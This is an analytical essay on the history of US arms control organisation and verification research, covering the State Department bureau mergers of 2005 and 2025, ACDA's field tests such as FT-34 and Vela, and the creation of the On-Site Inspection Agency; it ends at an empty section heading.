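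Condoleezza Rice, the new Secretary of State, announced the merger of the two bureaus in July 2005. The resulting Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had new offices for intercepting weapons shipments, countering terrorism and long-range planning. Officials who supported the change argued that traditional treaties could do little about terrorists, or about governments that would sign and then cheat. The inspectors had advised against enlarging the verification bureau, but it grew because Congress would accept the new structure only if some arms control offices moved there. It was the only bureau backed by a law, though the law may not fully explain its growth, since the bureau was also the closest to Bolton's views.

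The department created the merged bureau on 13 September 2005, one day after it finished consulting Congress. Three of the new bureau's offices had no employees. A panel of political appointees met in near secrecy, without the department's personnel specialists, to choose the acting office directors. For five of the twelve offices, including the one that dealt with the NPT, the panel chose people who were not career civil servants from the merged bureaus, passing over candidates with more than 20 years' experience.

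Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), spent ten months reviewing the change and published its findings as *State Department* (2009). GAO compared staffing, promotions and departures before and after the change, interviewed the officials responsible, and checked the process against eight practices drawn from successful mergers. State had generally followed one of the eight, partly followed two and neglected five. It had also never defined its goals in a way that let anyone test whether it had met them.

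| Arms control, nonproliferation and verification bureaus | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Civil service positions | 312 | 308 |
| Foreign Service positions | 48 | 43 |
| Foreign Service positions vacant | 17% | 28% |
| Civil service positions vacant | 10% | 17% |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Staff ranked just below them | 64 | 80 |

The department had promised less top-heavy management. It cut seven senior executives, but the next rank down grew by 16. Total positions hardly changed, so most of the damage was the loss of experience, which is harder to count. State officials gave the auditors the clearest figure when they said that the office overseeing the IAEA and the NPT had lost nine of its 14 staff because of the reorganisation.

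The Under Secretary had also lost access to the President by 2008, when Graham testified to Congress and asked it to restore that access. Two decisions about South Asia suggest the effect of losing it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American law required the President to certify that Pakistan was not pursuing a nuclear weapon. ACDA argued that he could no longer do so. The State Department resisted, but President George H. W. Bush eventually agreed with ACDA. Between 2005 and 2007, the government negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. State's own nonproliferation experts warned that the deal would make the treaty look like a tool for use only against adversaries. They lost the argument inside the department, which wanted better relations with India. Holum admits that getting their argument heard at a higher level would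 almost certainly not have stopped the deal, but he thinks it might have won something in return, such as an Indian commitment to eventual disarmament.

### How specialists lose out to generalists

The State Department has two career systems. Foreign Service officers are diplomats who move to a new post about every three years, while civil servants do not rotate. Most of ACDA's staff were civil servants, and some had worked on the same issue for 15 to 25 years.

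Civil servants who specialise in one field can be promoted within it only if it has senior posts open to them. According to the Arms Control Association, the department cut senior positions after 2005 and reclassified the posts heading the offices for the NPT, the IAEA and the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as Foreign Service jobs, which reserved them for diplomats. Holum says the specialists are left to draft talking points and answer questions for someone who is still learning the subject. The most gifted leave or never join, so the next diplomat has fewer people who can explain the subject.

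The department's justification is that a skilled diplomat can master any topic. Holum thinks it is easier to teach a physicist to negotiate than to teach a generalist arms control in three years. He also names several Foreign Service officers who were very good at arms control, including Ledogar, but says that officers who spend years on the subject often see their careers stall.

The promotion figures support him. GAO found that about 12 percent of Foreign Service officers in the nonproliferation bureau were promoted each year in 2004 and 2005, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. In the three years after the merger, only two officers in the new bureau were promoted. The head of a task force that surveyed these officers in 2006 said that regional bureaus prefer to reward regional expertise, and that few diplomats understand what the arms control bureaus do. The wars in Iraq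 and Afghanistan were also drawing diplomats away. As a result, diplomats avoided jobs that specialists could not get, which was bad for both groups.

Ratz (2013), in *Organizing for Arms Control*, used case studies and wide-ranging interviews to argue that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decisions on these subjects. Holum, who quotes the study at length, cites its claim that senior posts were going increasingly to Foreign Service officers and "crowding out" technical experts. GAO's numbers do not show this for the earlier years. Diplomats filled 12 of the higher-ranking posts in both 2004 and 2008, while the total rose from 91 to 100. The balance may have shifted between 2008 and 2013, or which posts the diplomats held may matter more than how many. Interviews are much better evidence of why people left than of how many did.

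### The reorganisations of 2010 and 2025

The next change partly restored a separate bureau for arms control. In October 2010, under Hillary Clinton, the department turned the verification bureau into a Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance and gave it the lead on multilateral arms control, the test ban and chemical weapons. The change affected fewer than 35 of about 325 employees, according to Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*. Officials said that combining arms control and verification work would build verification into agreements from the start. Senator Richard Lugar objected that the same people should not both negotiate agreements and verify them. Congress had 15 days to act on the plan and did not. Afterwards, Holum notes, the most senior official working only on verification and compliance was a deputy assistant secretary, one rank lower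 than before.

The bureau later became the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged it with the nonproliferation bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. The merged bureau reports to an Under Secretary who already oversaw the bureau for military relations and arms sales. Rubio also gave this Under Secretary a new Bureau of Emerging Threats and the existing bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement. None of these five bureaus has "verification" or "compliance" in its name.

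In March 2026, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno described the new structure to the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno 2026). He said the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation handles export controls, civil nuclear agreements, visa checks to protect technology, the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and talks with other nuclear powers. He credited it with bringing one civil nuclear agreement into force and completing negotiations on five more in just over six months. He said it had also sent more than 100 diplomatic messages aimed at stopping missile-related shipments. Nearly all the finished work on his list is nonproliferation or nuclear trade. The arms control work consisted of talks and plans, including a plan for an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

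The Bureau of Emerging Threats deals with hostile uses of technology in cyberspace, in outer space and under the sea, and malicious uses of AI and quantum computing. Most of the work DiNanno described is diplomacy and efforts to penalize adversaries. He mentioned one example of verification, a recent American inspection of China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica, the first since 2012, to check compliance with the Antarctic Treaty.

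The 1999 law still gives the Assistant Secretary for Verification and Compliance "principal responsibility" for supervising those subjects. Congress never required a separate bureau, so the head of a merged one can presumably hold the title. But it is hard to see how verification could be the principal responsibility of someone who also runs export controls and nuclear trade agreements. The Under Secretary also kept the title of senior adviser to the President, which a State Department page still used in January 2019. Both cases suggest that titles and legal duties are easier to preserve than the arrangements that made them useful.

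The 2025 merger came with layoffs. In 1999, by contrast, a senior State official said the merger would not reduce the total number of positions (Government Executive, *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye*, 1999). In October 2026 the department's inspector general reported that the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on paid leave for employees who had received layoff notices a year earlier (Newhouse, *Cut first, measure later*, 2026). The Senior Foreign Service, the top ranks of American diplomats, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026 (CBS News, *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*). These figures cover the whole department, so they are a poor guide to how many arms control specialists have left, but the losses make it less likely that experienced diplomats will fill the gaps.

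### The case for a larger office

Some people who have worked in these bureaus think the 2025 merger was a good idea. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former deputy assistant secretaries, argue that arms control loses policy disputes inside the State Department because the office responsible for it is weak. In 2024, the under secretary in charge of arms control had the smallest policy staff of any under secretary, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger. Presidents of both parties gave important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes ignored the office's experts. In its last days, the Biden administration removed three Indian nuclear organisations from an export control list, which Schwartz and Wier believe a stronger office might have prevented.

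Schwartz and Wier's remedy is to give the under secretary control of military aid, police training and counterterrorism money, which could be offered to a foreign government that acts on nonproliferation or withheld from one that doesn't. The new bureaus would also roughly double the staff and might attract ambitious diplomats to the office. Schwartz and Wier also doubt that the old division made sense, since both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs. DiNanno agrees, and told the Senate that the two bureaus had often been at odds.

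This is a serious answer to the problem Graham and Holum describe, because it offers a way to win arguments against the department's regional bureaus. But the extra power belongs to the Under Secretary, and arms control has to compete for that person's attention. DiNanno called arms control "only one part of my portfolio", and that portfolio now has an annual budget of $9.1 billion, mostly foreign assistance. An under secretary who also has to deal with drug cartels may have less time for a treaty that could take years to negotiate. Before the merger took effect, Schwartz and Wier warned that funding and staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus.

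New START is better evidence for keeping the work inside State. American diplomats negotiated it in 2009 and 2010, a decade after ACDA closed, led by Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary who ran the verification bureau. Holum counts the treaty among the Obama administration's major achievements, even though he thinks the merger failed. DiNanno considers it badly flawed because it left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and all of China's, but those are objections to its scope, and organising the government differently would not have brought China into the talks. The treaty is still not conclusive evidence, because Obama wanted it and the government still employed people who had worked on earlier ones. It doesn't show whether a foreign ministry can do something harder, which is to keep such people through a decade when nobody is negotiating.

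### Proposals since the merger

Former officials have suggested several ways to repair the damage. The simplest would be to enforce the bargain of the late 1990s. In 2008, Graham asked Congress to write it into law, with separate bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation and a guaranteed seat at the National Security Council. Holum doubts this would work, because the department had its chance and "dropped the ball". Reif (2008) points out in *Fact Sheet on Strengthening Arms Control and Nonproliferation* that the bureaus would still belong to an organisation that puts regional relations first.

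Graham himself preferred a new independent agency, and Ratz reached the same conclusion. In *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* (2021), Goodby and Koplow proposed a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency to cover new technologies as well as nuclear weapons. They argue that it could offer specialists a whole career, as the US Space Force was meant to do, instead of rotating them through unrelated jobs. It might also absorb the Defense Department's inspectors. They admit that the agency would then lose one of ACDA's advantages, the ability of a small agency with one mission to move quickly, and that a large inspection service would soon dominate its budget.

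The main objection to reviving ACDA is that some of it no longer exists. Holum mentions its general counsel's office, which had an exhaustive record of past negotiations and knew the exact terms of every treaty. A new agency would also need legislation, which Reif expected to take several years. In a 2021 debate at George Washington University, reported by The GW Hatchet, Gottemoeller argued for less "all-encompassing" solutions. She wanted more technical staff in the existing bureaus, though she said State had limited legal authority to hire them.

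Holum's preferred compromise is an independent agency that relies on the State Department or another department for administrative services. It could start faster and stay small. But the host department could "starve it into submission", so Congress would have to protect the agency's funding and deal with it directly. Reif describes a similar option, a semi-independent agency inside the State Department, modelled on the one that manages nuclear weapons inside the Energy Department.

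A president could appoint a White House adviser without waiting for Congress. Goodby and Koplow suggested this as a first step toward their agency, with staff from several departments supporting the adviser. Obama had already tried something similar when he put Gary Samore in charge of nonproliferation at the White House. Holum thought that Samore was excellent but that the post was as weak as Stassen's in the 1950s. Goodby and Koplow worry instead that the temporary step could become permanent because the right moment for a new agency never comes.

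Goodby offered another idea at the 2021 debate, a research establishment staffed by first-rate scientists. He had led the group that designed ACDA's integration into State. The group had argued that the department would gain a team of technical experts, but he was not sure that such a team had ever emerged. Robert Gallucci, a former ambassador, worried that a body that did research but rarely made policy would lower the quality of debate, and said that ACDA had been able to recommend policy. His concern is reasonable, but a research body would be less vulnerable to a change of president than an agency that argues for treaties. It would also give specialists somewhere to work between negotiations.

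The department could reform careers internally without creating a new body. The 2006 task force proposed requiring diplomats to serve in a specialist bureau before joining the Senior Foreign Service, but three years later the department had not acted on the proposal. The requirement would make arms control jobs more attractive to diplomats, but it would not help civil servants, who also need senior posts of their own.

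Any remedy that requires a law depends on members of Congress who care about the issue. Amy Woolf, who advised Congress on nuclear weapons for many years, said in the same debate that very few did. Their interest came in short bursts, and they no longer kept expert staff on arms control as they had when it was a continuous process. She advised against even using the phrase "arms control" in Congress, because many members did not see it as a way to reduce risks to national security.

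## Running a verification research programme

The research establishment that Goodby suggested in 2021 would have to produce working verification methods as well as studies. A method must work at a real site, with ordinary inspectors and unreliable scales. Both sides must believe its results, even though one of them owns the site and probably the instruments. It must also reveal nothing about the inspected object beyond what is being verified, since no government will disclose its weapon designs to get an agreement.

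The need to verify warheads conflicts with the need to keep their design secret. An X-ray is good evidence that a metal case contains a warhead, but it also shows how the warhead is built. Mayhew and colleagues cite the need to protect such information as a key reason why weapons are harder to check than civilian nuclear material. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to find out how serious the conflict is, and then to get around it.

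### Research through other departments' contractors

ACDA had no laboratories, and the 1961 Act required it to make full use of existing ones. It contracted with other departments, or with companies and institutes that had already done similar work, usually for the Defense Department. The contractors could reuse data that ACDA could not have afforded to collect, but they often had to wait for it. An internal history of the Johnson years by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) mentions many such delays, one longer than two years. The Defense Department also refused to give ACDA the detailed weapons data it wanted for its own estimates of how much money arms control would save.

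In ACDA's early years, its military research staff spent so much time managing contracts that they did less research themselves. The outside studies also often didn't come from questions the staff were working on. This improved when ACDA's analysts began ordering specific tools, such as computer models of a nuclear exchange, which they used to judge proposed limits on missiles. The agency also trained several contractors to answer questions quickly, because a study is little help to negotiators who have already settled their position.

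The research changed what the agency thought worth proposing. Its first studies assumed that inspectors on the ground would have to verify everything without satellites or intelligence. This required so much access that ACDA doubted any government would accept it. Later studies relied more on national technical means, as the 1972 missile agreements would. Some studies also had unexpected uses. For example, the IAEA drew on part of one by Johns Hopkins University when it drafted safeguards for plants that process nuclear material chemically.

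### The Cloud Gap field tests

Paper studies could not show how well inspectors would do at a real base, so in 1962 ACDA and the Defense Department set up Project Cloud Gap to run field tests. In the first, at Fort Hood in Texas, four-man teams spent five months trying to count armoured vehicles. Later teams inspected airfields, watched shipments leave four missile plants, and searched parts of Arizona and Nevada for signs of underground nuclear tests. ACDA had completed seven tests by the end of the Johnson administration. In summer 1968 it ran another with Britain on Salisbury Plain, with NATO observers present.

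The Defense Department supplied most of the people and the bases, which made the tests affordable for ACDA but dependent on the department's continued support. In 1967 Congress used the defence budget to end the department's participation. Cloud Gap ended as a joint project on 13 September, while its most ambitious test, FT-34, was still under way. ACDA then had to repay the department for all its support, including soldiers' pay.

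### Forty real warheads and 32 fakes

FT-34 grew out of an American offer at the United Nations in 1965. The United States would transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Each would obtain the uranium by dismantling warheads while the other's inspectors watched. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wanted to know whether the inspectors would be convinced and what secrets they would learn. The full results are in ACDA's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969).

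Between June and October 1967, 26 inspectors followed four batches of weapons through four American nuclear plants. All but one were serving officers, and they had ten days of training. Each batch contained ten real weapons due for retirement and eight fakes. The organisers divided the inspectors into teams of two or four and gave them four levels of access. A team had to call a weapon real unless it could give a reason to doubt it. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the plants, recorded all the classified information on view.

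| Access to the weapons | All judgements correct | Fakes caught | Classified items exposed | Items exposed in a purpose-built plant (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only, with markings taped over | 49% | 3% | 34 | 1 |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 | 3 |
| Also photographs and more advanced radiation detectors | 75% | 53% | 60 | 5 |
| Also X-ray plates | 81% | 62% | 112 | 59 |

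At the lowest level, the inspectors caught almost none of the fakes and rejected 15 percent of the real weapons. They would have done better by calling every weapon real without looking, which would have been right 56 percent of the time. The scores at the higher levels partly reflect the quality of the fakes, because the designers expected one of the four types to pass as real even when X-rayed. Larger teams did not do significantly better.

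Many of the leaks came from objects that nobody had considered secret. Empty shipping containers revealed the dimensions of the parts they had held. The length of an external antenna on one weapon revealed its radar frequency. One team picked up a tiny sample of material in a work area, and analysing the sample revealed classified information.

The inspectors did far worse in the laboratory, where they used the host's equipment to check the recovered uranium and plutonium. The hosts cheated in 187 of 504 operations, and the inspectors caught them seven times. Most of these successes followed an equipment fault or a careless remark. In one case, a technician unaware of the deception mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of a machine overnight. Three professional scientists later repeated some of the work and caught nothing.

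Tracking the weights did not help either. In the worst case, the inspectors' figures were off by 800 pounds, which was only about 3 percent of a batch's weight but nearly as much as all the fissile material recovered from a batch.

ACDA concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the dismantling to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. They would also need a laboratory under their own control. A purpose-built plant with standard tools and masked weapons could protect nearly all the secrets at the lowest level of access, but inspectors would still have to guess whether the weapons were real. The agency recommended another full test at the actual plant with the actual weapons before any foreign inspectors arrived.

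Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had doubted from the start that the test was worth doing. *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo to the AEC's commissioners, repeats their objection that the government had already decided it did not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of material left military stocks. This objection is hard to answer for the 1965 offer, and someone should have settled it before the test took 43 person-years of work. It would not apply to a treaty that limited the number of warheads. The staff had also expected few surprises, and they may well have been right about the general conclusions. But nobody could have worked out beforehand that inspectors would catch 3 percent of the fakes at one level of access and 62 percent at another, and a negotiator deciding how much access to demand needs such figures.

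Moscow had rejected earlier versions of the offer and did not take up this one, so the negotiators never reached the question for which the test had produced a careful answer.

### Vela and the cost of starting late

Research on detecting nuclear tests had the opposite problem, since negotiators needed answers before researchers had them. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring posts would be enough to police a test ban. New American data then suggested that small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. When the United States presented these data in January 1959, the Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the question. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty about verification among the problems that hampered the talks until the Soviet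 Union resumed testing in 1961.

The American response was Vela, a programme started in 1959 by the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. One part dealt with underground explosions, another with detecting high-altitude explosions from the ground, and a third with satellites. Vela spent tens of millions of dollars a year in the 1960s, many times ACDA's budget for outside research. Its first satellites went into orbit a week after the 1963 test ban took effect. Its seismologists put standard instruments in about 120 stations around the world and shared the recordings with anyone who wanted them. Geologists used the data to help establish the theory of plate tectonics. Many scientists who worked with the data later became experts on test bans.

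Vela also tested an argument against banning underground tests. Albert Latter, a physicist close to the hydrogen-bomb designer Edward Teller, had calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. In 1964 the programme created a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome with a 5.3-kiloton explosion, and two years later it set off a much smaller explosion inside. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. This result was awkward for supporters of a complete ban, but it gave them a measurement they could use when designing ways to detect muffled tests.

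A military research agency could pay for satellites and nuclear explosions, which were far beyond ACDA's budget. It could also keep working through years when the talks stalled, because the armed forces wanted to detect Soviet tests whether or not there was a treaty.

### What smaller countries could do

Sweden and Norway achieved a lot in seismology with much less money. Sweden's defence research institute ran its own seismic station at Hagfors. Norway's NORSAR began under a 1968 agreement with the United States, which paid for a large array of seismometers north of Oslo, and Norwegians ran the array. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international seismic network. Swedish scientists chaired the group, and a NORSAR scientist was its scientific secretary.

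The group spent nearly 20 years on trials and data formats, at first with no prospect of negotiations on a complete ban. When those negotiations began in 1994, negotiators could build on this work, unlike in 1958. A large trial of the network in 1995 became the prototype for the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has still not entered into force, but much of the monitoring system operates.

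In 1983 Canada created a verification research unit inside its foreign ministry, with a budget of roughly C$1 million a year. The unit paid universities and companies to do most of the work. Diplomats could ask it for help directly, and it supported Canada's efforts at the United Nations to agree on general principles of verification. Its best-known project, PAXSAT, studied whether countries other than the superpowers could build their own satellites to verify treaties. The engineers thought they could, but no treaty called for such a satellite and nobody built one.

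Britain gave much of the work to what is now the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) at Aldermaston, which designs British warheads. Its seismologists helped build arrays in Scotland, Canada, India and Australia in the 1960s. After a defence review in 1998, the establishment also began studying how to verify the dismantling of warheads. Its staff knew what a warhead looks like inside and what a foreign inspector must not find out, an advantage that neither Canada nor Sweden could match.

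Between 1988 and 1990, Britain also ran mock inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention was being negotiated at the time, and many governments feared that short-notice inspections would expose military secrets. British diplomats could report the results of their own government's trials, and this experience helped shape the convention's rules on managed access. Such exercises are probably the cheapest useful research a government can do, because they need no foreign partner or new equipment. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* proposes similar exercises in data centres.

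### Experiments with the other side

All the inspectors in FT-34 were Americans, so the test measured their accuracy but could not show what a Soviet inspector would have believed. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreements over how to measure the explosions had helped keep it from entering into force. American officials wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers calculate the size of the explosion from how fast this happens. Soviet scientists preferred seismology, which does not require foreigners to work near a nuclear device.

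In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The two governments then negotiated a protocol that allowed the cable method for tests planned above 50 kilotons, together with seismic measurements. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

tomsmilton, who runs a company that develops AI verification tools, calls the experiment key to the development and adoption of nuclear verification technologies. The claim about adoption is easier to defend than the one about development. American engineers had used the cable method at home for years, and one more explosion taught them little about it. But Soviet officials could see what the equipment recorded next to one of their own devices, and both sides worked out how to bring drilling crews and tons of equipment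 onto a closed test site. The scientists also got to know each other, which helped when their laboratories began working together on nuclear security in the 1990s. The protocol itself was hardly used. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test before the treaty took effect, and the United States stopped in 1992.

The UK-Norway Initiative, which ran from 2007 to 2015, had a harder problem because Norway has no nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, Britain could not show Norwegian inspectors anything that would help them build one. For their first exercise, in Norway in 2009, the partners used a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt and swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear state dismantling a weapon, and British experts played the visiting inspectors. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access.

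The partners also built an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or red light. This let inspectors use a sensitive detector without seeing its readings, which avoided the trade-off that FT-34 had measured. But the inspectors have to believe that the host has not rigged the light, and the host has to believe that the device is not secretly storing data. AWE could have built a good detector alone, but Norway would have had little reason to trust it. Designing it together let each side examine every part.

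Sweden and the United States joined the two countries in another partnership from 2015 to 2019. None of this work has yet been tested in a real dismantling under a treaty. The earlier talks among the United States, Russia and the IAEA came closer to that. According to Mayhew and colleagues, those talks produced only possible approaches for plutonium, and had not settled how to authenticate the equipment when political interest faded.

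Joint research is slower than working alone, and it shows the partner which methods of cheating a government has thought of. A government should therefore probably run some evasion tests by itself first, as the United States did in FT-34. After that, more research alone adds little to the partner's confidence.

### Who does the work, and who may read it

ACDA's experience suggests that contracting out research works best when the agency keeps enough scientists of its own to ask precise questions and use the answers. But GAO's *Coordination of Federal Arms Control Research Program To Be Improved* (1980) found that ACDA had stopped formally assessing what each study contributed to its operations or negotiations. The agency had also disbanded its research council in 1970, partly because bureau heads traded favours there. Each bureau then ran its own programme, which officials said had impeded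 the exchange of ideas.

GAO also found that for at least five years ACDA had not coordinated other departments' research, as the 1961 Act required, and could not estimate how much research there was. Other departments had sent it incomplete information or none. Their officials told the auditors that they knew better what research they needed, and that central planning might reduce the range of policy options. The second point has some force, since Vela flourished without ACDA's direction. But a negotiator still needs someone who knows what all the laboratories have found, and a small agency cannot force larger ones to share their findings.

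Openness makes research easier to trust and helps with recruitment, as Vela's shared earthquake data did. Universities also insist on it. ACDA had to revise its contracts in the 1960s because academics wanted the right to publish. Yet a State Department council screened even unclassified studies for anything that might embarrass an ally, and ACDA once temporarily classified draft papers from an unclassified project until the university agreed to changes. Weapon designs and the best ways of cheating have to stay secret, but keeping the design of an information barrier secret would defeat the barrier's purpose.

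Giving the work to a weapons laboratory is risky because the laboratory may have a stake in the outcome. In 1978, while American negotiators were working on a complete test ban, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore urged President Carter to keep testing. Their laboratories had the government's best experts on nuclear explosions and the most to lose from a ban. Such laboratories can do honest research and still steer a programme by choosing which problems to study. They also help decide what is secret. In FT-34, the AEC's specialists decided which items were classified, and this determined how much classified information each method appeared to reveal. A sensible government would keep a second group of experts at a university or seismic institute to check the laboratory's conclusions.

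### Keeping the money

ACDA's spending on outside research fell from almost $6 million in 1966 to about $1 million in 1975. It recovered to a planned $4.2 million in 1980, but inflation had offset much of the increase. The agency also held back research money during the year in case it ran short of operating funds. In 1978 it committed 64 percent of its research money in the last month of the year. GAO warned that staff would rely less on research that might not arrive in time, and ACDA officials said the uncertainty had already discouraged some contractors.

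Funding shared among departments is not necessarily more secure. In 1995 an Air Force laboratory that funded much of the outside research on monitoring test bans had a budget of $11.3 million from seven sources, according to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). ACDA contributed $150,000, just over 1 percent. A programme with seven sponsors can survive losing one, but no sponsor has to defend the whole programme. The Defense Department's own budget for arms control technology was $66.4 million in 2001 and was due to fall to $37.6 million in 2003, according to the department's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002). An emergency supplement may explain part of the drop.

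Verification research is often hard to defend in a budget dispute because nobody can say which treaty will need it. ACDA's staff argued that they had to study many possible agreements, since any of them might suddenly interest Moscow. It took two decades for a treaty to need the Swedish and Norwegian seismologists' work, and no treaty has yet needed PAXSAT. A programme can improve its chances of being useful by spending most of its money on problems that many treaties would share, such as tamper-proof sensors or rules for managed access. It can then reserve expensive field tests for proposals that a negotiator has asked about.

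## Organising inspectors and escorts

ACDA borrowed inspectors from the armed forces for its 1967 field test and trained them for ten days. When the United States had to send inspectors to Soviet missile bases twenty years later, it still had no permanent body to do it. According to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, part of an official history that the Federation of American Scientists republishes, the country had carried out one inspection in 1987, under an agreement that let four officers visit another state's large military exercises. The INF Treaty, signed that December, allowed the two sides more than 340 inspections in its first year.

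### Five months to build an agency

A task force of ten officers began planning on 1 December 1987, a week before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Its leader, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, recalled that there was "no money, no people" for a new agency. His most urgent question was whether to put the inspectors in the Defense Department or in ACDA.

Early estimates, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, put the requirement at up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. ACDA then had 188 people and a budget of $29 million. The treaty might take effect by April, and the task force thought only the Pentagon could find, train and equip so many people within 90 days. ACDA would probably have had to borrow Defense staff for up to three years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also worried about Soviet inspectors on American bases.

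Some State Department and ACDA officials objected and wanted a larger role, according to another chapter republished by the Federation of American Scientists. State led relations with Moscow, and ACDA chaired the interagency process that supported the American delegation to the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's joint body for disputes. A National Security Council group heard the objections but still recommended Defense.

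The task force was probably right about the deadline. But ACDA was too small for the job partly because earlier administrations had cut it, even though the Act of 1961 had made American participation in inspections one of its functions. A government that wants civilians to carry out inspections has to build up a civilian agency well before it signs an agreement.

The Defense Nuclear Agency, which already had staff and a supply system, made a strong case for running the inspections itself. But the planners feared that a subordinate office would lose out when competing for people and money, and the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs decided on a separate agency. Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, and it had a charter eleven days later.

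The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Fiscal Year 1989 Evaluation* (1989) describes a three-member executive committee, drawn entirely from the Pentagon, that oversaw the agency. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition chaired it, and the other members were the Under Secretary for Policy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee relayed policy that the departments had settled in the interagency process. Other departments had a say in the agency through its appointments. The Secretary of State had to agree to the choice of director, and the three deputy directors came from ACDA, the State Department and the FBI, with the FBI's deputy handling counterintelligence.

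Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been the defence attaché in Paris, took over on 1 February. About 40 people joined him a week later in borrowed offices. By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors and 50 escorts, but it was badly short of support staff, and people were working 60 to 70 hours a week. Ratification took longer than planners had expected. The treaty entered into force on 1 June and the first inspections began on 1 July, which gave Lajoie five months to prepare instead of three.

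Congress's auditors at GAO later recommended roughly that much time. Their report *Arms Control* (1991) concluded that a government should identify and hire trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and that it needs the money before ratification. The agency turned out smaller than the early estimates, with about 200 staff and an operating budget of $40 million in fiscal 1989. That budget understates the cost, since GAO also found that many departments did not record treaty spending separately and left out the pay of full-time military personnel.

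### A short-notice inspection from start to finish

The treaty allowed five kinds of inspection. Baseline inspections checked the first declarations, elimination inspections confirmed the destruction of missiles, and closeout inspections confirmed that a base had stopped all work with the missiles. Portal monitoring kept a resident team at a factory gate. Short-notice inspections let each side return to declared sites, including closed ones, until 2001. The following describes an American short-notice visit.

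The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handled official treaty messages, gave Moscow at least 16 hours' notice before a team landed. The notice named the arrival airport but not the base the team would inspect. The ten inspectors, at least two of them linguists, usually met in Washington and flew to Frankfurt, where a field office gave them the permitted equipment and final instructions. A US Air Force plane then took them to Moscow. Teams bound for the eastern Soviet Union went through Yokota in Japan to Ulan-Ude. The treaty required an American diplomat to meet every team on arrival, so the embassy in Moscow opened a special unit.

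After landing, the team chief told the Soviet escorts which base he wanted to see. The Soviets could then no longer move missiles or launchers out of it, and they had about nine hours to get the team there. That was enough time to tidy up or cover unrelated equipment, but not to hide a missile regiment.

The team had 24 hours at the base. Inspectors counted the treaty items and measured missiles, stages and launchers against the dimensions in the treaty's database. The agency had written standard procedures for measuring the parts of each missile, because two teams using different methods on the same object could record a discrepancy where none existed. Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout. If the inspectors wanted a photograph of something doubtful, an escort took it with the inspectors' camera and each side kept a print.

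The team chief then wrote a factual report in English and Russian, which he and an escort signed before the team left. If they disagreed about an object or a right of access, they tried to settle it on the spot. If that failed, the chief recorded the disagreement and the governments took it up, if necessary in the Special Verification Commission.

American chiefs had wide discretion because their teams were out of direct contact with Washington. Lajoie had no time to write comprehensive guidance, so he interviewed and chose every chief himself. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," he said, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. Most of the first 20 chiefs had at least 15 years' service, spoke Russian and had commanded small units. Many procedures came from their experience, and the two governments codified them only in December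 1989, almost 18 months after inspections began.

A 24-hour visit took up about two weeks of each inspector's time. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) found that most trips lasted seven days, including travel and briefings, and it allowed another seven for preparation, debriefing and rest. For ten inspectors, that comes to 140 working days.

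### The inspections in numbers

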